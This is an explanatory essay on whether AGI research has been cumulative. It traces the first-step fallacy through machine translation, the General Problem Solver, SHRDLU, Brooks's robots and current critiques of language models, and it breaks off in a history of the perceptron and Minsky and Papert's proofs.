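# Does research on artificial general intelligence build on earlier AI work? The evidence from history

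## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Researchers have worked towards it, on and off, since the 1950s, and they disagree about whether their progress has been cumulative. Some think researchers are getting closer to AGI by adopting what worked before, improving it, and avoiding mistakes that others have already made. Others think that projects keep starting over, or that the early successes were real but did not lead towards AGI. Much of this disagreement is about history, and enough documents survive to check it. However, both sides tend to argue about several questions at once, and they define AGI differently.

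### General and narrow AI

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, give chess playing, medical diagnosis and theorem proving as examples. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses two examples to separate how general a system is from how good it is, which people often treat as the same thing. A pocket calculator does only arithmetic but beats every human at it, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

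Definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, from reading and writing to long-term memory, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. For Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a system can also count as general if it has the potential to solve any problem, given the right experience. A new machine that learns very well but has little experience might therefore meet Wang's definition but not OpenAI's.

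Wang adds that AGI projects copy human intelligence at different levels. Some imitate the structure of the brain, while others imitate human behaviour or the ability to solve particular problems, and the best way to achieve one of these aims is usually a poor way to achieve the others. If Wang is right, an advance towards AGI in one sense may not be an advance in another.

Whether AGI has already been achieved also depends on how it is defined. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Erika Johnson reports that four scholars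 at the University of California San Diego argue in the journal *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence, at least if individual humans do. Joscha Bach, who was early to adopt the AGI label, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet.

### How the field came to split

The founders of the field did not separate general from narrow AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months in the summer of 1956 studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They conjectured that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included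 both networks of artificial neurons and the idea that thinking consists largely of manipulating words by rules, so the field's two main traditions were on its agenda from the start.

Melanie Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls that Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and that *Life* magazine in 1970 quoted Marvin Minsky as giving it three to eight years. Neither prediction came true. Through the 1970s and 1980s, on Wang's account, mainstream AI moved to problems in single domains, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) describes a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", each competent in one area of expertise. Machine learning researchers continued in this direction in the 1990s and 2000s, building models from data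 for specific tasks. According to Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, many of them were quick to distance themselves from the name "AI", which had fallen into discredit.

Difficulty was only part of the reason some researchers stopped pursuing general intelligence. In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson compares the field's history to a mountain climb in which some climbers gave up the peak because their equipment had become so useful elsewhere. Researchers had search methods and statistical models that worked on problems in biology, business and defence, and they went to work on those instead.

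The larger aim came back in the 2000s under a new name. Goertzel was editing a book with Pennachin, provisionally titled "Real AI", but thought the title too controversial. According to his *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997, but Goertzel learned of this only later. The book appeared in 2005 or 2006 (accounts differ), a workshop of about forty people met in 2006, and regular conferences began in 2008. Wang writes that many of these researchers saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from work on single problems. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a count that found more than forty organisations doing research on AGI by 2017. The largest AI companies have since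 made AGI their stated goal.

### Four terms

Symbolic AI programs reason with explicit symbols, rules and logic that people have written. The General Problem Solver, an early example, took a goal such as solving a puzzle and broke it into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one.

A neural network is a model made of simple connected units, each of which adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a result. A training procedure goes through many examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections to bring the output closer to the right answer, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. This is called "deep learning" when the network has many layers.

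In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind to play the board game Go, was rewarded for winning.

A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a very low one. The model can write whole pages by repeatedly picking a next word and adding it to the text.

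These terms can all apply to the same system, so they do not name rival camps. "Language model" describes a task, "neural network" a kind of machinery, and "reinforcement learning" a way of training. A present-day chatbot is usually a neural network that engineers first train as a language model and then adjust by reinforcement learning. A historian who counts each tradition's successes separately can easily count the same success three times.

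### Four questions that people run together

The claim that AI research "builds on earlier work" can be an answer to any of these:

- Do later systems descend from earlier successes?
- Do researchers take up failed methods again?
- Do they avoid mistakes that somebody has already identified?
- Would an observer have seen the progress at the time?

Descent is the most familiar of the four. A later system descends from an earlier one if its builders started from an existing method, program or result. If they also improve on it, the advance is an increment. A revival is the return to wide use of a method that most of the field had abandoned. It does not fit neatly into either side's account, because the researchers do build on earlier work, but on work that their predecessors had dismissed.

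An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that in 1975 a team builds a program that learns to read handwritten postcodes. It reads tidy writing but fails on anything slanted, because all the training examples came from clerks with neat handwriting, and the team explains this in a report. The funder dismisses the program as a toy and ends the funding, and other researchers drop the method too. In 1998 another team wants to read doctors' prescriptions. It finds the learning rule in an old textbook and writes its own program around it. The team loses two years because it, too, collected only neat handwriting, but it eventually succeeds, using a much faster computer than the first team had. Its success brings the method back into general use.

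The prescription reader descends from the postcode reader and revives a method that would have looked like a dead end in 1975. The second team made the known mistake, which was documented in a report that nobody on the team had read. If the team had worked out the learning rule for itself, without ever opening the textbook, both programs would perform exactly as they do now, and a graph of reading accuracy over the years would look the same, but the prescription reader would not descend from the postcode reader. Performance figures alone therefore cannot establish whether one program descends from another.

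The fact that research builds on earlier work also does not show whether anyone is getting closer to general intelligence. Both programs in the example only read handwriting. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the inference that an early success must lie on a path to the final goal. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation.

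### What one project can take from another

Reuse means taking an idea, an algorithm, code, data or a lesson from earlier work. Each kind of reuse leaves different evidence.

Reuse of code is the easiest to check. Shared files, a version history, a licence notice or a plain statement of which program the team started from is enough to establish it. A team that rewrites everything has reused no code, even if the new program does the same thing as the old one.

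The evidence that a project reused earlier data is a paper naming the dataset it used. How the team used the data also matters. A project that trains a model on an earlier project's examples has taken something from that project. Testing two systems on the same benchmark, a shared test set with a score, lets researchers compare them but doesn't show that either drew on the other.

Because an algorithm is an exact procedure, a detailed match between two algorithms is strong evidence that the later one built on the earlier, if there was also a way for the procedure to be passed on, such as a citation, a textbook or a student who changed laboratories. Otherwise, the match may be an independent rediscovery, as in the altered version of the postcode story.

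Ideas are harder to track, because almost any idea has a precursor if described loosely enough. The Dartmouth proposal mentions neuron nets, self-improvement and a role for controlled randomness in creative thought, so a generous reader could trace most of later AI back to it. Statements by the later researchers about where they got an idea and what they did with it are better evidence, preferably if made at the time and not in a memoir. A citation alone is weak evidence, since authors also cite out of courtesy.

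A project can reuse earlier ideas without reusing the algorithms or code. Pennachin and Goertzel report that in Novamente, their own attempt to combine several AI traditions in a single system, most of the borrowed ideas had to be "reinvented". Novamente can reasonably be said to have built on earlier work if we count ideas, or to have largely started over if we count algorithms and code. Conversely, in Nilsson's mountaineering story, camps that disagreed about the route up still shared equipment, such as the programming language LISP and methods for searching graphs.

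Lessons are the hardest to establish. Doing so requires a record of the failure, some sign that the later team knew of it, and a design decision the team made because of it. The absence of a repeated mistake is not enough, because the later team may just have had a faster computer or an easier task. People can also learn the wrong lesson. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large, ambitious, state-backed AI effort of the 1980s, fell short of its promises. Pennachin and Goertzel think researchers took this as proof that building an integrated general system is a bad idea, when the real fault was that the project had no underlying theory of how the mind works. They were building an integrated general system themselves, so they may have had an interest in reading the failure that way.

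### The main positions

The accumulation view is that methods and results add up over the decades and researchers mostly avoid known errors. The opposite view is that each wave of projects discards most of what the last one made. Dreyfus denied that improvements on narrow tasks were any progress towards general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel argue more mildly that solving isolated subproblems helps, but less than most researchers assume, because the best design for one part of a mind on its own is often not the best design for that part within a whole mind. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, a technology scholar who was working in AI when the term AGI caught on, objects that the label belittled narrow work, much of which later helped to advance machine intelligence.

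Two further disputes concern how progress happens and how visible it is. The economist Robin Hanson expects it to come from many small improvements, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights to matter most. Goertzel and his co-author Wigmore argue that partial progress is hard to see because the parts of a general system show little ability until they work together.

Several of these positions are compatible. For example, Bryson can be right that work on games produced useful methods even if Dreyfus is right that people had no good reason to hail each game-playing program as a step towards general intelligence.

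### Why forecasters should care

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever produced the past gains will keep producing them. This is reasonable if the gains came from increments along one line of work, but not if the largest gains came from switching to a method outside the mainstream, because the earlier trend was based on different methods. In the postcode example, a forecaster in 1985 who extended the record of the methods then in favour would have left out the one that later outperformed them.

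How much warning an advance gives is a separate question. Governments and companies have time to prepare if general ability develops through intermediate results that outsiders can recognise. But if the parts look unimpressive until someone combines them, the result may surprise nearly everyone even after years of steady work.

The confusion over definitions also affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out several targets that forecasters use. One is a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another is a measurable effect on the wider world, regardless of the system's particular abilities. Two forecasters who use different targets can give dates decades apart without disagreeing.

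Some past forecasts were too early, and others may have been too late. Simon's twenty-year deadline passed in 1985 with no such machine close to being built. In surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 that Mitchell cites, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2060, which looks late if one accepts Brockman's judgement of September 2026. Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. He was about right by the San Diego scholars' standard but too early by Bach's.

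## Whether early successes were steps toward general intelligence

Simon gave an argument for his forecasts. In 1957 he announced that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched that of the human mind. He could point to real programs, but Dreyfus objected to the second claim, that the range of such programs would keep growing until it matched the mind's.

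### The first-step argument

Dreyfus had criticised AI since the 1960s, but he stated the argument most fully in 2012, crediting Bar-Hillel with the idea. He disputed the belief that researchers had been, in words Mitchell quotes, "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, which would make even a trivial improvement count as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus wrote that someone climbing a hill is certainly getting higher but has no assurance of reaching the sky.

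Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Premise 1: A program succeeds at a limited version of something that takes intelligence in people.
- Premise 2: This is good evidence that the method will reach the full ability only if the remaining difficulties resemble the ones already overcome.
- Premise 3: The limited success does not reveal what the remaining difficulties are. There may be a serious problem ahead that nobody has noticed.
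- Conclusion: Limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting that the project will succeed.

Dreyfus remarked that calling a program a "first step" toward general intelligence assumes that further steps can lead there.

An early success therefore does not guarantee that researchers will reach the goal, though the goal may still be reachable, even by the same route. Dreyfus went further, writing that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was possible at all. To support this, he needed a separate argument about the human mind. *Toward the Starting Line* (Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie, 2017) summarises his view that human intelligence rests on something non-symbolic, which programs made of explicit rules would miss. It adds that neural network researchers received his views more warmly than the symbolists did, which is unsurprising, since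 he was mainly criticising the symbolists' approach.

An early success can also be only weak evidence that a method will lead to general intelligence. Suppose that one method in ten can reach that goal, that all of these pass some toy test, and that eight in ten of the dead ends pass it too. A method that passes then has about a 12% chance of being a good one, up from 10%. If only one dead end in ten could pass, the same success would raise the chance to 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters, in each historical case, how easily a dead end could have achieved the same success.

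### Machine translation

In June 1952, when the first conference on machine translation met, Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reports that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, and that the year's research had cost about three million dollars.

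Early results in machine translation gave researchers some reason for optimism. In 1952 they simulated by hand a program that did little more than look up each Russian word and print one or more English equivalents. An expert in the subject could usually make sense of the output with enough effort. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, reports that researchers went on to solve thousands of other problems, such as how to handle idioms and how to fit a dictionary into a small memory. A public demonstration in 1954, in his view, proved nothing to the experts but turned translation into a contest of national prestige. A writer in Asia Times blames the favourable choice of Russian test sentences for the exaggerated hopes that followed.

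Bar-Hillel complained that the solved problems were many but also the simplest. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he illustrated the harder kind with a child's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen because they know the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which no dictionary contained. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because of what they already know, and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it would also work for a computer.

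Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this hopeless because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

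Bar-Hillel also explained why machine translation seemed nearly finished. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if most of its words have two or three meanings. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each. Only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations remain, so it looks as though the program has done nearly all the work. But the four remaining words are the ones that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for this mistake, because the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent could not be completed with any amount of effort.

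For decades Bar-Hillel seemed to be right. In 1966 a review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that enormous spending had produced little of use, and funding collapsed. In 1995 a Canadian researcher gave a conference paper called *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch, 1996). However, Bar-Hillel's claims went beyond the existing method. He had written that no "existing or imaginable" program could determine the meaning of "pen" in the story, and that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator.

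Present-day language models resolve the sentence easily. They learn facts about boxes and playpens from an enormous amount of training text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia for them, and they use the surrounding words much as Weaver proposed. Bar-Hillel had warned against letting a machine choose between meanings by frequency, and had called speculation about learning machines premature at best. Such speculation was premature in 1962, and he was right that the early successes with dictionaries and rules did not show that a working system was close. But he was wrong to conclude that no other method could produce one.

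### Puzzles and toy blocks

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon made a bolder claim when they named the program they began in 1957 the General Problem Solver. It chose subgoals by finding a difference between the current state of a problem and the goal, then looking for an action that would reduce it. This was enough to prove theorems in elementary logic and to solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The search procedure was general, but for each new puzzle a person still had to describe the possible states, list the permitted actions, and specify which actions reduced which differences. For problems less clearly defined than puzzles, writing that description is often most of the work.

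The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which Britain's Science Research Council commissioned to help it decide what to fund, was critical of general problem-solving programs. James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, wrote the main survey after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He allowed that these programs might interest psychologists, but found their performance on actual problems "always disappointing". When programs did succeed, he attributed it to the large amount of human knowledge about one subject that programmers had built in.

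His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. If a program is looking for a sequence of ten moves that leads to a goal, and each position offers ten possible moves, there are 10^10, or ten billion, sequences to check. A computer that checks a million a second needs almost three hours. If each position offers twenty moves instead, the number of sequences rises by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the search takes about four months. With forty moves, it takes more than 300 years. Faster hardware has a limited effect. With ten moves per position, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three moves further ahead in the same time.

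Researchers avoid the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb for which moves the program can ignore. A rule that leaves only two of the ten moves at each position cuts ten billion sequences to 1,024. But as Lighthill pointed out, such rules came from human experience with the particular type of problem, so chess heuristics don't make a program better at anything else. This makes premise 3 more concrete. A program can succeed in a small world through exhaustive search, which stops working when the world gets bigger, or through knowledge of that world, which doesn't transfer to others.

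SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis at MIT, was the program that most tempted people to see a step toward general intelligence. It conversed in English about an imaginary table with blocks on it. It stacked the blocks when instructed, asked for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous, and answered questions about where things were and where they had been before. Lighthill admired the thesis and reported that it had revived some researchers' optimism about the whole field, but he did not share it. He pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient" for slow conversation about a table top, which was so restricted that the program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems about it. In a wider world, the program would need far more knowledge and would have to search through it for each sentence. He thought Winograd's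 real contribution was to the study of how people use language.

Lighthill's judgments of research programmes were weaker than his judgments of individual computer programs. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in the same volume that the work Lighthill most wanted to dismiss was basic research with a clear aim of its own, to find out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. Some of Lighthill's examples also turned out to be wrong. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted, but ordinary phones now recognise both. His forecast that nobody would build a general system with a large knowledge base in the twentieth century held up much better, and he declined to speculate about later periods.

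Not everyone who worked on toy problems committed the fallacy. In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), the roboticist Brooks recalls that researchers chose to work with blocks because, with the tools they had, they could make progress there on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence. They did not expect a single breakthrough to achieve it. He adds that the tree search used in early game-playing programs became a basic tool of computer science. An early program can therefore produce something useful even if enlarging the program itself brings no further progress.

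### Common sense and the starting line

In 2021, Mitchell gave three newer examples of the same language. Journalists and companies had called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's question-answering system Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. She thought the mistake behind these claims was assuming that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum. Like Dreyfus, she saw common sense as the recurring obstacle to progress along it. Her idea of common sense included not only a stock of facts but also a basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies.

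Two of Mitchell's points strengthen the original argument. First, people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for them, but chess and calculation turned out to be easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement. An impressive performance is therefore a poor guide to how much work remains. Second, neural networks can learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the training data that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. A network that relies on one may match human scores on a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. Mitchell drew a more cautious conclusion than Dreyfus, leaving open whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

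Her three examples led to mixed results. Deep Blue's specialised chess machinery did not develop into anything general, and Watson's commercial successors disappointed, but GPT-3's direct successors can do far more than it could. All three had been called steps toward general intelligence in much the same words, so those descriptions did not help identify which would lead to further progress.

Alpcan and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists in Melbourne, took a related but more hopeful view. They argued that ordinary research could not yet make incremental progress toward AGI, because existing learning algorithms were too far from human flexibility and understanding, and nobody had defined those terms precisely. They expected incremental progress to begin once somebody made the missing conceptual leap, and suggested looking for that leap in control theory and other engineering disciplines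 that study whole systems interacting with an environment.

This claim is hard to assess because the paper does not say how to recognise the line. It placed the field behind the line partly because AGI research was still a niche pursuit with few conferences and journals, which is no longer true. In the same year, 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. An admirer of those models could say the transformer crossed the line, a sceptic could say nobody has crossed it yet, and the paper gives no way to decide between them.

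### Starting over with simple robots

In 1991 Brooks, then at MIT, proposed to stop building on the toy-world tradition. Burfoot gives a sympathetic account of his reasons in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011). Brooks thought that AI suffered from "puzzlitis": researchers invented obscure logical puzzles and then showed that their new systems could solve them. He also objected that they spent years organising abstractions unconnected to anything a machine could sense. He proposed to define intelligence as whatever an agent needs to survive in the real world, and to build it from the bottom up. Perception and movement had taken far longer to evolve than logic or language, so he considered them the real challenge. His robots would constantly sense their surroundings and not need an elaborate internal model of them.

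This was a serious answer to the first-step argument, because a robot in a real office has to cope with whatever is there, so its builder can't leave out the hard parts. The programme also looked cumulative. If one student built a robot that collected empty drink cans, the next could teach it to fetch coffee.

According to Burfoot, that is where it failed. A typical robot worked in some situations and failed badly in others, so a newcomer who inherited one had no solid base to extend. Robots were also slow and expensive to build, and a researcher who might lose three years' work to a faulty gripper had good reason to avoid risky ideas. Burfoot was promoting a rival programme, which may have made him more alert to this one's faults, but Brooks is about as critical of the two research communities he joined at the time. He wrote that by 2018 neither had achieved its early goals. Researchers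 still could not simulate much of the behaviour of a worm with 302 nerve cells, although they had a complete map of its wiring.

In 1993 Brooks's group moved on from insect-like robots and began work on Cog, a humanoid robot. Dreyfus thought that this leap repeated the first-step fallacy. Working in real surroundings prevents one version of the mistake, in which a toy world hides the difficulty of the problem, but researchers can still wrongly assume that a good mechanical insect is a step toward humanlike intelligence. The programme did have a practical legacy. Burfoot credits Brooks's work on navigation and obstacle avoidance with a key role in the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner.

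### The argument applied to language models

Two of the best-known researchers in machine learning now say about language models roughly what Dreyfus said about symbolic programs. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to plan. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were the wrong place to start.

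LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. In lectures he has compared a language model's training text, about 10^14 bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and about two million nerve fibres carry perhaps one byte a second each from the eyes to the brain. That is also about 10^14 bytes, and it shows how physical things behave, which people rarely write down. He also argues that errors accumulate as a model produces text. If each new word has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, that probability is 37% for a hundred words and less than 1% for five hundred.

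Sutton argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world as a result of its own actions. He adds that it has no goal by which to judge outcomes and, unlike animals, does not keep learning from experience in ordinary use. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, because experience, unlike human text, is unlimited.

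The calculation about errors is the easiest of these to answer. Like the count of the search tree, it applies only if nothing intervenes in the process, so it fails if the model can notice a mistake and go back. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length do this regularly, and they complete chains of reasoning thousands of words long. The same training weakens Sutton's point about goals, since the model is rewarded for solving the problem and not for imitating anyone. His point about learning in ordinary use is harder to dismiss. A model can consult notes or earlier conversations, but the strengths of its connections do not normally change as people use it.

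Defenders of language models also point to tasks that critics had declared out of reach. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun had made nearly the same mistake as Bar-Hillel with the pen, by assuming that a model can't learn a fact from text unless someone has stated it. Language models also did well on a test that Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed in 2012 and named after Winograd. One question is what is too big if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big". They designed the questions to require common sense and to resist simple word statistics, but by about 2020 language models were getting roughly 90% of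 them right.

Mitchell's point about shortcuts may well explain success on a single question, as may the fact that a famous example soon ends up in the training data. These explanations are much less convincing for a system that translates, writes programs and answers questions about physics without a separate design for each. A dead-end method could easily have managed a conversation about toy blocks, but it is harder to see how one could manage all of these tasks. The evidence that language models are on a path to general intelligence is therefore considerably stronger than anything Simon had in 1957. It does not guarantee that they are, or show that more of the same training will produce the abilities Sutton finds missing.

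Burfoot wanted researchers to devote themselves to compressing large collections of English text, which requires a good model of what is likely to come next. In 2011 he predicted that they could reuse the result for translation, parsing and telling apart the meanings of a word, and would do dramatically better than the specialists. If the result proved useless for anything but compression, he wrote, people should abandon the idea. His prediction was broadly correct, as language models later took over these tasks. But he expected progress to come from compact theories of how language works, and it came from networks with billions of adjustable connections.

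LeCun and Sutton both propose discarding less than Brooks did. LeCun's world models are still neural networks that learn by prediction, as language models do, but they learn mostly from video instead of text. Sutton wants to put reinforcement learning at the centre, and companies already use it in training their chatbots.

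## Neural networks: given up and taken up again

Both LeCun and Sutton would keep the neural network, a method that most AI researchers had given up by 1970. No other abandoned method in AI has come back so completely, which makes it the main test of whether researchers reuse failed work. The test is biased toward finding that they do, since people have studied this revival closely because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many other methods deserved a second attempt and never got one.

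### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron in 1958. At its simplest it is one artificial neuron. Each input x is 1 or 0, on or off, and has a weight w, the strength of its connection. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and compares the total with a threshold, θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise

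The learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If t is the right answer, y is the unit's output and η is a fixed step size, then:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

new θ = θ − η(t − y)

Suppose that w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6, and that the right answer for the input (1, 0) is 1. The total is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. With a step size of 0.5, w₁ rises to 0.7 and θ falls to 0.1, while w₂ stays the same because its input was 0. The unit now gets this example right, but it may now get another one wrong. Rosenblatt showed that the corrections still stop after a finite number of steps if some setting of the weights gets every example right. Much of the later dispute was about this condition.

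His team built the Mark I, a machine with 400 light sensors in a square "retina", 512 association units and eight output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed connections. Learning changed only the connections from the association units to the outputs, so researchers now call the machine a single-layer perceptron.

Before the perceptron was built, Rosenblatt simulated it for the press on an IBM computer. After some training, it judged correctly in 97 of 100 trials whether a square was on the left or the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that the demonstration required little of the perceptron, which compared images by how much they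 overlapped on its retina. It therefore did not recognise a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape, and it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size placed at random.

### What a single unit cannot compute

Exclusive-or is the rule "one or the other, but not both". A unit that computes it must output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Putting each case into the perceptron formula gives four inequalities:

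- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no combination of weights and threshold will work, however long the training.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2.

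| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was already known in 1969. In 1961 the engineer J. K. Hawkins published a review that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He wrote that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general way to train the intermediate units. The task in the table is small enough for a person to choose the weights by hand, but a network that recognises handwriting needed a rule for finding them from examples.

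### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky built a neural network machine in 1952 that simulated a rat in a maze with 40 artificial neurons, according to *Neural Networks 1900 1990*, from Berkeley's Data 182 course. He later lost faith in the approach, and in the 1960s he and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to establish exactly what perceptrons could not do. They published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

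Minsky and Papert studied single-layer perceptrons in which each association unit receives signals from only a small part of the retina. Without such a limit, one association unit connected to the whole retina could do the entire task by itself, and there would be no point in asking what these perceptrons can compute. One of their test tasks was parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even. With only two points, this is the exclusive-or function. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point.

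Another task was connectedness, or deciding whether the lit points form a single piece. If each association unit covers only a small circle, four long figures that differ only at their ends are enough to prove that a perceptron cannot do this. The original figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins it into one piece, but changing both leaves it in two. If the perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly, changing either end alone must raise the weighted total above the threshold. No association unit covers both ends, so changing both adds the two increases together, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. The argument is the same as in the exclusive-or proof, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

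Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof about networks with several layers of adjustable connections. They wrote that it was their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. They allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks. They sounded surer in a 1971 report for MIT's funders, where they wrote that virtually nothing was known about one kind of network with a hidden layer, but that they believed it could do little more than a simple perceptron.

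Many people mistook the conjecture for part of the proof. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, quotes Minsky's 1994 remark that the book was often cited but never read. A later article in the science newspaper The Scientist, *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, wrongly reported that a one-layer perceptron could not compute "x OR y", which it can do with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

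David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary step for the final design. He added that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots, which hardly shows that they lack intelligence. This was a fair reply to the parity result, but Block had no method for training deeper networks and could say only that they remained mostly unexplored.

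### How the question came to be closed

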